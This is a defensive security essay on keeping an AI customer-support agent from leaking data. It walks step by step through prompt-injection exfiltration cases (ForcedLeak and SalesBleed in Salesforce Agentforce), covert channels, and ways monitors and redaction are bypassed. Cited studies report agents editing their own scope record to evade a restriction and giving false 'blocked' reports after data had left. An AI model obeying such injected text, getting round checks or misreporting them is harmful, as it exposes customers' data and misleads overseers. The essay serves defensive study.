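FIDES compares a call's recipients with the people who may read the data, but an allowlist checks only the host. Checking the host is enough only if every request the host accepts sends the data only to people who may read it. This is often not the case, because the recipients also depend on which account receives the data, whether that account is public, whether the host forwards the request, and who owns the domain at the time.

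Data can reach the wrong readers even without an attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, describes developers who asked coding agents to summarise a change, attach screenshots and submit the work for review. Glow found over 13,000 internal images that developers at more than 300 organisations had made public on GitHub. Most coding agents need access to GitHub, so a typical allowlist would have permitted these uploads. The developers wanted the images on GitHub, but wanted only their colleagues to be able to open them.

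### One host, many accounts

Suppose the shop keeps customers' photographs of damaged parcels with a cloud storage company and adds that company's host to the agent's allowlist. Thousands of other businesses use the same host, and an attacker can open an account there too. If a hostile ticket makes the agent upload order records to the attacker's account, the allowlist permits the upload.

Whether a rule can tell the two accounts apart depends on how the service identifies them:

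- If the account is part of the host name, as in `shop.storage.example`, an exact host name is enough. A wildcard such as `*.storage.example` would permit every customer's account.
- If it is part of the path, as in `storage.example/shop/`, the proxy has to decrypt the request to check it.
- If only the credential identifies the account, the shop's upload and the attacker's can have the same host, path and method.

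The AI provider's API, which the allowlist has to include, can create the same problem. Suppose the provider also lets customers store files, and identifies each customer by a secret key. A hostile ticket could contain a key to the attacker's account and instructions to upload the order records with it. The attacker would then download the records from their own account. This works only if the agent can compose its own requests, for instance by running code. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds cannot use the attacker's key.

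The shop can prevent this by restricting the agent to the shop's own account at the destination. The proxy removes any credential the agent's programs put in a request and inserts the shop's own, so an upload goes to the shop's account. The proxy could instead refuse requests with an unfamiliar key, which would also alert the shop to a possible attack.

For this to work, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and handle every way the service accepts credentials. Some storage services issue temporary addresses that themselves grant permission to upload a file. If an attacker supplies such an address, replacing the key elsewhere in the request may not change where the file goes. The proxy should therefore refuse these addresses unless the shop issued them.

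Account binding also doesn't determine who can read the files in the account. A hijacked agent could upload a file to the shop's own storage and then create a public link to it. The shop should turn off public sharing for that account, or at least make it a separate action that the agent isn't permitted to take. The images Glow found probably went through the developers' own accounts, in which case binding the agents to those accounts would not have made a difference.

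### Reads, paths and parameters

Allowing only HTTP methods intended for reading, such as GET, blocks ordinary uploads. This works for a courier's tracking site but not for a model provider, because the agent has to send text to the provider to get an answer.

A GET request can still carry data in its URL, but the data leaks only if an attacker can learn what the request contained. Storage services often let account holders log requests made to their accounts. If a hijacked agent requests a file from the attacker's account and uses a customer's name as the filename, the name appears in the attacker's log even if no such file exists.

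Fixing the path and parameters leaves less room for data. For the courier, the shop could permit only addresses that consist of `/parcels/` and a 12-digit number. That number could still be a customer's phone number, so a stricter rule would accept only parcel numbers from orders in the shop's database. This leak is unlikely because the attacker would also need access to the courier's logs. The same rule would protect less on a shared host, where the attacker might be able to read the requests through an account. Narrow patterns also stop working when a supplier redesigns its site, and the agent can't track parcels again until somebody updates them.

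### Hosts that contact other hosts

Some hosts will fetch any address they receive, as Bing did in SearchLeak. Slack previews links by default in messages from apps as well as people (Embrace The Red, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, 2024). An agent that can post to Slack can therefore make Slack send requests to servers that the agent's own allowlist forbids. Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, an index of the firm's reports, includes one on groups of AI agents that abused public web scanners, which visit a website on someone's behalf and report on it. A security team might well put such a scanner on its agent's allowlist.

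The shop's proxy can check a redirect. But when a listed host contacts another server itself, that request doesn't pass through the proxy, which logs only ordinary traffic to the listed host.

The best fix is to turn off the fetching feature, as apps that post to Slack can do with link previews. For services that mainly fetch pages, the proxy can refuse requests containing an address outside the list. This works only if the proxy detects the address, which an attacker may be able to disguise. The shop also has to know about every fetching feature on every listed host, including features that vendors add later.

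### ForcedLeak, September 2025

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of customers and sales. Its Agentforce product adds AI agents that read and act on those records. The Web-to-Lead feature lets a business put a form on its public website and saves each reply as a lead, the record of a possible customer. Anyone who fills in the form can therefore write text that an agent may later read.

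The security firm Noma Security used this feature in an attack it named ForcedLeak:

1. The attacker submits a lead containing hidden instructions.
2. An employee later asks Agentforce about the lead. The agent follows the instructions and collects the email addresses of other leads.
3. The agent's reply includes an image whose address contains those email addresses.
4. The browser checks the image's domain against Salesforce's Content Security Policy (CSP). The domain is on the list, so the browser sends the request, and the attacker's server logs the data.

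The domain had expired, but it was still on Salesforce's allowlist. Noma bought it for about $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). The entry was a wildcard, as Willison notes, so the new owner could use any host name under the domain.

Salesforce's browser policy permitted images from that domain, as intended. The mistake was to assume that the domain would not change hands. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, quotes a warning that such a domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control". Noma ran its logging server on Amazon's Lightsail hosting service, so a check on the server's IP address would have shown only an Amazon machine.

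Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce received the report on 28 July 2025 and the flaw was made public on 25 September. In between, Salesforce regained control of the domain, corrected its CSP and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for its agents.

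A regular review of domain ownership would have caught this fault with little effort. The reviewer records who owns each domain on the allowlist, when its registration expires and which feature needs it, then deletes the entries that nobody needs. If reviews happen every three months, an attacker who acquires a domain just after one can still use it for up to three months. Checking expiry dates also misses domains that an owner sells while the registration is current, and the shop can't make a supplier renew. Subdomains need a separate check. If a supplier stops renting a cloud server but leaves a subdomain pointing to its address, an attacker may be able to claim that address without buying the domain.

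### What the trusted list covers

PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains the new control. When Agentforce replies inside Salesforce's web app, software replaces every address that isn't on the trusted list with `[URL_REDACTED]`. It covers Markdown images and links, and addresses in HTML and CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance. Removing links stops employees from clicking through to an attacker's server, which a CSP can't do. The control doesn't restrict the agent's tool calls, for which PromptArmor recommends other defences, such as human approval.

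An allowlist doesn't prevent leaks if attackers can collect data through an allowed site. Salesforce advised customers to add the outside sites their agents need and gave forms.google.com as an example, according to Dataconomy (2025). Anyone can create a Google form and read the answers, the same weakness that exposed Superhuman's users. The advice is surprising so soon after ForcedLeak, because an attacker using a Google form wouldn't even need to buy a domain.

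PromptArmor warns against wildcards that include sites where users publish their own content. The warning should also cover exact host names, because allowing even forms.google.com alone is risky. PromptArmor also recommends blocking images from each trusted address unless the business needs them. An employee could then still click a link to a Google form, but the browser wouldn't automatically contact the host to load an image.

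### SalesBleed, September 2026

A year after ForcedLeak, Zenity Labs found a way past the redaction. It described the attack, SalesBleed, in two reports published on 24 September 2026. Alex Apostolov and three colleagues wrote the report on data theft, and João Donato and three colleagues wrote the one on phishing through Slack.

The attack again began with a hostile lead. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), the agent in Zenity's test could read customer accounts as well as leads. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but that an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach. If the agent's job was only to process new leads, limiting its access to those records would have protected existing customers' data.

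Accounts differ on how the data got out. Poireault attributes the leak to DNS lookups, which evaded the redaction. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, doesn't mention DNS and says the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so an untrusted image address stayed in the reply and the browser sent the data when it loaded the image.

Both accounts could be right if the data was in the image's host name, which the browser must look up before requesting the image. A host name can hold about 250 characters, enough for a company's name and the size of a deal. A leak through that lookup might also explain why the CSP didn't prevent the theft, since a CSP controls which images a page loads but may not stop every name lookup.

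ForcedLeak relied on a bad entry in the allowlist. SalesBleed worked because the redaction failed to recognise an address that wasn't on the list, so reviewing the listed domains would not have prevented it. The link filter in EchoLeak had the same weakness, and a sanitiser that keeps only a few permitted elements would be safer here too.

A resolver that refuses unlisted names would stop such lookups from the shop's own server. Salesforce couldn't rely on this, because the lookups came from its customers' networks, where staff browse the open web. Even on the agent's server, a wildcard weakens the protection. If the resolver permits every name under `partner.example` and an attacker acquires that domain, a lookup of `ann-lee.partner.example` gives the attacker the customer's name before any connection opens.

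Antipov reports that Agentforce could tell the employee it had blocked the content when the data had already left. Such a message is poor evidence that a control worked, so a company investigating an incident should check its network and DNS logs instead.

SalesBleed also worked through Slack. If a link contained CRM data, the data leaked as soon as Slack fetched the link's preview. Embrace The Red had described this danger two years earlier. Separately, Agentforce could reply in Slack discussions without asking the user or clearly showing who had started the action, so an outsider could make a company's agent post phishing messages. An allowlist can't prevent this, because Slack is the correct destination, the colleagues are entitled to read the message, and the harm comes from what they do after reading it.

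Poireault reports that Salesforce fixed the redaction on 18 August, and Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed this fix the next day. On 20 August, Zenity confirmed that Slack messages showed who was responsible. By 21 September, it had confirmed that the remaining problem was fixed, with risky Slack actions now requiring the user's approval by default. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used SalesBleed in a real attack.

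### Inspecting what leaves

When a host has to accept free text, the shop can inspect it for private data. A proxy might look for general patterns, such as card numbers, or for the exact names and addresses in the records the agent has just read. Exact matching should produce fewer false alarms, but a hijacked model can evade it by translating the data, encoding it or splitting it across requests. Inspection is least useful for traffic to the model provider, which is supposed to contain customer data. There, the shop has to rely on binding the connection to its own account.

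Masking removes some of the data before the model receives it. PromptArmor describes a Salesforce setting that replaces selected values with placeholders, so that a hijacked model can't encode the originals. The setting can detect names, email addresses, phone numbers and company names by pattern, or mask whole fields by sensitivity. Pattern matching could have hidden the company names in Zenity's demonstration, but PromptArmor doesn't list deal sizes among the patterns, so an administrator would have had to mask them by field. If software later restores the real values in the reply, it must leave the placeholders inside URLs unchanged, or it will put the customer's data back into the attacker's link.

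### The shop's four destinations

For each host on the support agent's allowlist, the shop needs to know who could read data sent there and what rule would restrict those readers.

| Destination | Who could read the data | Rule beyond the host name | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order server | Staff with access to the order | The staff member's own token | The agent writes private data in a note that other staff can read |
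| Mail service | Anyone the agent writes to | A check on every recipient | An approved recipient forwards the message |
| Model provider | The provider and the owner of the account | The shop's key, and only the path that runs the model | The provider mishandles or loses the data |
| Courier's tracking site | The courier and any later owner of the domain | GET requests for parcel numbers in the shop's orders, plus ownership reviews | The domain changes hands between reviews |

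If nobody can say who will be able to read what the agent sends to a proposed fifth destination, the shop should leave that destination off the list. The shop can instead write a narrow tool that fetches the one thing the agent needs and gives the model no control over the rest of the request.

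## How to state what the controls guarantee

A guarantee for the shop's support agent should state which effects the controls rule out and what has to be true for them to work. It would be wrong to say only that the agent is safe, because even when the shop checks tool calls, encodes replies and limits outbound traffic to a short list of destinations, an attacker can still use a ticket to get a small refund or cause a false summary.

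### The form of a sound claim

A sound claim has this form: whatever the model outputs, the system carries out only permitted effects, provided that the listed assumptions hold.

An effect is something that happens outside the model, such as a payment, a delivered email or an open connection. Let m be any sequence of model outputs, E(m) the effects that follow from it, and P the effects that the policy permits for this user, task and recorded state. If A stands for the assumptions, the claim is:

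A ⇒ E(m) ⊆ P, for every m

"Every m" includes outputs that an attacker dictates word for word, so the claim doesn't depend on how often the model resists an injection. It still holds if the shop switches models.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, use this form for a server that holds several companies' data. Their goal covers every sequence of tool calls in a user's session, and they assume the attacker fully controls the agent. They point out that passing n trials puts an upper bound on how often something happens, but doesn't show that it can't happen.

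Their experiment, which ran 373 trials across eight model configurations, also shows why the permitted set matters. In one design, the model specified which company's data to retrieve, and the server checked that the user's credential covered that company. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the model requested out-of-scope data 26 times, and the server supplied it every time. The check worked as specified, but the credential covered several companies, so P was too large. Baig and colleagues then removed the company from the tool's arguments, so that no call could request another company's data. This narrower policy was sound, but it assumed that the agent could not change the record of its own scope. The agent had permission to edit that record, and in 12 of 56 trials it did so to get around the restriction.

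### Testing the assumptions

The claim for the support agent rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How the shop can test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every path to an effect goes through a check | List the programs and credentials that can move money, send mail or open connections, then attempt forbidden effects by each route | A route that nobody listed |
| The calling identity is genuine | Send calls with expired tokens, altered tokens, tokens for other services and other users' names in the arguments | A stolen login session that is still valid |
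| The agent can't change the policy, the monitor or their records | Try to edit or stop them from the agent's account, and compare the running policy with the approved one | An attacker with administrator rights |
| Tools do only what they declare | Run each tool in a sandbox, record its file accesses and connections, and repeat after every update | Behaviour that appears only later or for unusual inputs |
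| The checker and the executor read arguments alike | Give both the same odd values and compare how they interpret them | Odd values that the test leaves out |

Real products have broken such assumptions, as when Rovo's page-opening tool gave data a way out that the search switch didn't cover. Baig and colleagues found a much smaller failure in their own server, where a pattern for digits also accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic, and the program converted them to ordinary numbers. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could then grant access to the same company. The server now accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and refuses leading zeros.

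Tools need new tests after each update because approval covers only the version that somebody examined. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) studied tools whose descriptions were changed after approval to require extra operations during ordinary use. Claude Code performed these operations in 297 of 300 tasks, while another coding agent, OpenCode, performed them in none, although both had saved the new description. Only eight final answers were wrong across 2,100 tasks, so a user who checked only the answers would have noticed little. The shop can pin each tool to an approved version and treat any update as a new tool.

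An intact policy can still differ from the one the manager approved. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into rules that software can check. In its tests, an injected calendar event got through because the translated rule was weaker than the clause it came from. The guarantee therefore has to refer to the rules the server runs, and somebody has to compare those rules with the written policy.

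The shop should also ask how much harm a failed assumption would do. Baig and colleagues compare two places to enforce the limit on which companies' data a query can read. If the database enforces it, a query that tries to bypass it produces an error, whereas bypassing a module in the application exposes every company's data. Their production system used the application module because the stronger design requires changes to the database.

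### Calls, information and harm

"No unpermitted call executes", "no private data influences what leaves" and "no harm occurs" are different guarantees, though they can sound alike. Any one of them can fail while another holds.

Suppose a hostile ticket tells the agent to close the ticket if Ann Lee has a parcel on the way, and otherwise to leave it open. The agent is allowed to close tickets, so no unpermitted call executes. But whoever wrote the ticket can see its status, and so learns whether Ann has a parcel on the way. Conversely, if a broken check lets through a £5,000 refund, an unpermitted call has executed even if no private data influenced it.

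Preventing harm is harder still, because harm depends on facts that the policy doesn't contain. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *NOMOS* let through no attacks by its main measure, yet injected instructions diverted payments to people the user had paid before. In a travel task, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. The false pressure report that passed Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor is a similar case. The shop can list the harms that remain instead of promising that none will occur, and give limits where it has them, such as the most money an attacker could obtain in a day.

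### What a monitor can enforce

Software that checks calls one by one can support the promise about calls, but not a general promise about information. Schneider explained why in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). An execution monitor, such as a firewall or reference monitor, checks a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break the policy. Its decisions can depend on what has happened so far in this run, but not on what will happen next or what would have happened with different data.

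Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation has to be visible at a definite point in a single run. Access control is a safety property because a program violates it at the moment it attempts a forbidden operation.

A monitor can also use its memory of earlier steps. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states:

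1. It starts in the "no file read" state, where the program may send messages.
2. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the "file read" state and stays there.
3. If the program tries to send a message in that state, the monitor stops it.

This works only if the monitor recognises every way to read a file and every way to send a message. Schneider warns that some ways of sending may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For an agent, these would include the image requests and DNS lookups used in earlier attacks.

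A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, a shop could promise that no customer waits more than an hour for a reply, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule about forbidden actions, so a security claim is more informative when accompanied by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

The promise about information is a form of noninterference, which requires that changing a secret doesn't change what an observer can see. A single run can't show whether this holds. When the agent closes the hostile ticket, the log contains one permitted call. Whether that call leaked anything depends on whether the agent would have left the ticket open if Ann had no parcel on the way.

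*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats noninterference as a property of the whole set of possible runs. In one example, a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The policy requires the possible outputs to be the same whatever the secret is, and the program satisfies it. Changing the program so that it always outputs the secret can't break a safety property, because every run of the new program was also possible in the old one, but the change violates the policy. Removing some of an agent's choices may likewise make it leak more.

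A monitor can still prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule that implies noninterference, as Schneider notes. If each ticket starts with an empty memory, limiting lookups to the ticket author's own orders is such a rule, because nothing in the session then depends on other customers' orders. A monitor can enforce this limit because it can detect a forbidden lookup when the agent attempts it.

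### A machine-checked theorem and its limits

Researchers can prove noninterference more directly if they control the language in which the agent runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed such a language, LLMbda, in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. It is a small calculus for programs that prompt models, run code the models write, and track labels on data. They proved its security theorems in the proof checker Lean. The proofs are about the program that runs the agent and calls the model.

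The main theorem has to allow for a model that gives different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a secret has two possible values, and let μ and ν give the probability of each result that an observer could see under each value. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a program can get stuck or run forever. The theorem states that some third distribution ω, whose total is also at most 1, satisfies:

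μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r), for every result r

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω, and the secret makes no difference to what the observer sees. If the program fails to finish with probability d₁ under one value of the secret and d₂ under the other, the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most (d₁ + d₂)/2. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, that bound is 3%. The theorem therefore permits a small leak, because whether the program finishes can depend on the secret.

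Such a leak can grow if the agent keeps retrying. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL restarts failed plans from a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover, so an attacker could use repeated failures to extract a secret one bit at a time. They also found a leak in the tracking itself. If a secret determines whether a piece of code changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when that code runs. Otherwise the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value reveals information about the secret. Testing could easily miss this because each step looks harmless.

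Garby and colleagues then built an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both runs used GPT-5.2 and the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

These failures don't contradict the theorem. LLMbda lets a program "endorse" an untrusted value (relabel it as trusted), and the agent's plan had endorsed the file's contents. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, but endorsement can let an attacker influence a payment. Without endorsement, the software blocks this attack, but the agent can't complete tasks that require it to act on a file. With Qwen3.7-plus and no attacks, the agent completed its task in 30 of 48 runs, down from 36.

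The theorem also assumes correct labels on the data and checks in the tools that use it. Garby and colleagues modelled the bank and its data inside their language, so the proof doesn't extend to an outside payment service that behaves differently from the model.

Most agents rely on outside tools whose workings nobody has modelled. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for these agents and calls noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim". The monitor sees one proposed call at a time and can't look inside a tool. Proving noninterference would require comparing what the agent does under different secrets for every text an attacker might supply, which a finite sample of runs can't cover.

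PACE gives a narrower guarantee. It records known flows of data as a graph and cuts any recorded path from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. It also checks that the user's request authorises the effect. The guarantee doesn't cover paths missing from the graph, such as one created when the model paraphrases a secret. An attacker can also learn something from whether PACE refuses a call.

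The proofs and the experiments also cover different versions of PACE. If the authorisation check accepts a call that the path check has blocked, the experimental version can restore it, which may lose the separation that the proof relies on. In a small test against an attacker who adapted to the defence, this version stopped all 30 attacks, while 21 succeeded against the undefended agent. The result is encouraging, but the proof still doesn't cover the experimental version.

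### How much can leak through permitted requests

The ticket that closes only if Ann has a parcel on the way is a covert channel, a way to send information through something not meant to carry it. The term comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to whoever owns the program. An agent that has read a hostile ticket raises the same confinement problem.

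Lampson's program could write the data to a file that the program's owner reads later. It could also encode data in its bill, which the owner has to receive, although a restricted format would limit this to "a few bits or tens of bits". If the system prevents two programs from using a file at once, the program could signal by opening a file or leaving it closed, and its owner could read the signal by trying to open the same file. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could measure the change in speed.

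According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is usually a side effect of trusted software working properly. A daily limit on refunds creates one. If the server refuses a small refund because other customers have used up the limit, the person asking learns something about those customers' refunds.

Lampson's complete remedy is to let the customer determine everything that enters these channels, which may mean slowing the program to a fixed pace. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its amount.

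Suppose an agent may fetch only 64 fixed URLs, and an attacker can see which ones it requests. Each choice of URL carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so 20 fetches carry at most 120 bits. This calculation leaves out the timing of the fetches and the option of making fewer than 20, which the table adds.

| What the attacker can observe | Most that the fetches can carry |
|---|---|
| Which URL the agent chooses in each of 20 fetches | 120 bits |
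| The same, but the agent may stop early | 120.02 bits |
| 20 choices, and the second in which each fetch happens during one hour | About 295 bits |

Stopping early adds little because there are far fewer short sequences than sequences of 20. Timing adds much more. If no two fetches share a second, the agent can choose its 20 seconds from 3,600 in about 2¹⁷⁵ ways, which adds about 175 bits. A proxy that released one request every three minutes would remove most of the information added by timing, but it would make the agent much slower.

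Even 120 bits is enough to leak a name and street address. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space to choose from, each character takes about 5.2 bits, so "ann lee 12 mill lane" fits into 105 bits. The limit also has to apply to the total across all sessions that can read the same secret, or an attacker can send another ticket to get the rest.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps such a budget for each destination. It estimates how much hidden data a message could carry and delays or blocks suspicious messages once the budget runs out. It also removes invisible characters and standardises spacing and word choice.

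In tests with 15 ways of hiding data, Metere's monitor reduced the measured leakage to zero for every method it could disrupt without ruining the message. This is weaker evidence than the bound for the 64 URLs, because an attacker may know a method that wasn't tested. The bound covers every possible code based on the agent's choices from a fixed list.

### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

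A series of individually permitted calls can produce a result that the shop meant to forbid. Suppose the agent may update a customer's email address and may send order details to the address on file. An attacker submits a ticket claiming that Ann Lee has changed her email address. The agent updates it, then sends her order details to the new address. Both calls pass their checks, and the attacker receives Ann's data.

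Adding more checks on single calls won't necessarily help. Schneider showed that a program running under two monitors satisfies both policies, but neither policy here covers the sequence of calls. The shop needs a rule that does, such as refusing to email order details to an address that the agent has changed until the customer confirms the change from the old address. A monitor can enforce this in the same way as the rule against sending messages after reading a file. Basin and colleagues (2012) also count access rules based on past actions among the policies that monitors can enforce.

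To show that no sequence of permitted effects can produce a bad result, a designer can look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted effect preserves. For a daily refund limit of £200, the invariant is that the day's total is at most £200. It holds at the start of the day, when the total is zero. The server permits a refund of x only if the current total plus x is at most £200, so the invariant still holds after the refund. By induction, it holds after any number of refunds, whatever order the model requests them in. This argument is valid only if the server checks and updates the total in one indivisible operation.

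The record also has to outlast a single session. If the shop's monitor deleted its record of address changes when a ticket closed, the attacker could change Ann's address with one ticket and ask for her order with the next. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, criticise current safeguards for resetting in this way while the agent's memory and unfinished work carry over. A risk score that falls over time doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can wait until it has fallen far enough.

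Their own system keeps a permanent record once the agent's work breaks certain fixed rules. It cut the success rate of multi-round attacks from 88.4–97.6% to 0.1%. Part of their bound on unauthorised actions comes from ordinary rules and holds even if the model that reviews the agent's work helps the attacker. The rest depends on how reliably that model detects attacks, so only the first part is a guarantee in the sense used here.

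Delegation can spread a sequence of actions over several agents. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) evaluate the whole sequence instead of the final answer, and reduce both budgets and rights each time one agent calls another. Their system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated policy, so its implementation or coverage still fell short of the rules.

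An invariant rules out only the result that somebody thought to write down. The shop can make surprises less likely by giving the agent fewer kinds of call. If the agent has no tool for changing contact details, the attack on Ann's order can't start.

### What zero successful attacks can show

A clean test score is easy to mistake for a guarantee. Suppose attackers run 156 independent trials and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁶. Setting it equal to 5% gives:

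p = 1 − 0.05^(1/156) ≈ 1.9%

The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.9% on the attack success rate. Even a very low rate matters when an agent reads every message from strangers, because at 1.9% an attacker who sent 1,000 tickets would succeed about 19 times.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 episodes for each model and defence, but these covered only 13 tasks. If every repetition of a task gave the same result, the episodes would provide only 13 independent observations, and the upper bound for a score of zero would rise to about 21%. Garby and colleagues allow for this by calculating uncertainty from the number of pairings instead of the number of runs. They ran each model 141 times on the 47 pairings in which the agent's plan could plausibly serve the attack, so a perfect score supports a resistance rate of at least 92.4%.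 In the other 97 pairings, the attack needed actions that the plan would never contain, so those runs tested the separation of planning from reading more than they tested the labels.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) ran 949 different attacked cases from AgentDojo, but only once each for a given model and defence. The results cover the benchmark broadly but don't show how much they would vary if the cases were run again.

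A measured upper bound on an attack's success rate applies only to the kind of attack tested, and running more trials doesn't extend it to others. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 resisted all 119 attempts that used conspicuous override language, which gave an upper bound of 3.1% on its compliance rate. When the researchers removed the commanding lines and made the request calmly, the model complied in 84% of 150 attempts. When they suggested that everyone else agreed, it complied every time.

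Two defences can also reduce the attack success rate to zero for different reasons. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared a prompt telling the model to refuse risky actions with a gate that required a confirmation recorded by the platform. Both stopped every attack, even after the attacker had adapted over seven rounds. With the gate, the model proposed the harmful action in 83.3% of the final cases, and the gate blocked it each time. With the prompt, the model still proposed it in 36.7%, and the attacks failed only because the model didn't carry them through. The prompt also kept the agent from completing any of the 20 harmless tasks, while the gate blocked none of them. Yin concludes that a zero success rate in testing is not a guarantee.

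Yin tried to break the prompt and couldn't, so it may be stronger than argued here. The gate's guarantee is also conditional, because it depends on confirmation records that an attacker can't forge. Yin cites an earlier study of a similar gate, in which attackers succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of the confirmations were forged. Testing is most useful for finding false assumptions like this, which can't be found by reasoning about the rules alone.

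### A guarantee for the support agent

The shop could publish the following statement about the agent's work on customers' tickets:

> These limits hold whatever the AI model writes while it works on a ticket. The order server shows it only orders from the past 90 days that belong to that ticket's customer and that the signed-in staff member may see. The server refunds only those orders, up to £20 each and £200 a day in total, and only if the staff member may issue refunds. The mail service sends the model's messages as plain text, and only to the customer's address on file, which the agent can't change. The staff page displays the model's replies as plain text, so they can't run code, load images or create links there. The agent's server connects only to our order server, our mail service, our model provider and the courier. It uses our own account with the provider and sends the courier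 only parcel numbers from that customer's orders. The limits depend on five assumptions: the agent has no other route to orders, payments, mail or the network; our login and ticket systems identify staff and customers correctly; the agent can't change our rules, the software that enforces them or the records they use; our tools and staff browsers do only what we have approved; and the software that checks a value reads it the same way as the software that acts on it. Each ticket also starts without memory of earlier ones. We test all of this after every change. An attacker may still obtain undeserved refunds within the limits, or use up the daily total so that other customers have to wait. The agent may give staff or customers false information. The model provider and the courier can read what we send them. The timing of requests may reveal something about the ticket's customer, and a refused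 refund may reveal that others have used up the daily total.

A shorter statement might read better in an advertisement:

> Our AI agent is fully protected against prompt injection. Our security controls blocked 100% of attacks in testing, so your data never leaves our systems.

"Fully protected against prompt injection" suggests that the model won't follow a hostile instruction, which none of the three controls prevents. "100% of attacks" omits the number of trials, who designed the attacks and whether they could adapt. The last claim is false in normal operation, because the agent sends order details to the model provider.

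The shop admits more in the longer statement, but it is also easier to hold the shop to it. A single £25 refund issued by the agent, or one connection from its server to a fifth destination, would prove that a rule or an assumption had failed. The manager can also use the limits to decide what to change. If £200 a day is too much to lose to fraud, the shop can lower the daily total without waiting for a better model. If false promises to customers are the greater worry, somebody has to read the agent's emails before they go out, because a lower refund limit won't help.
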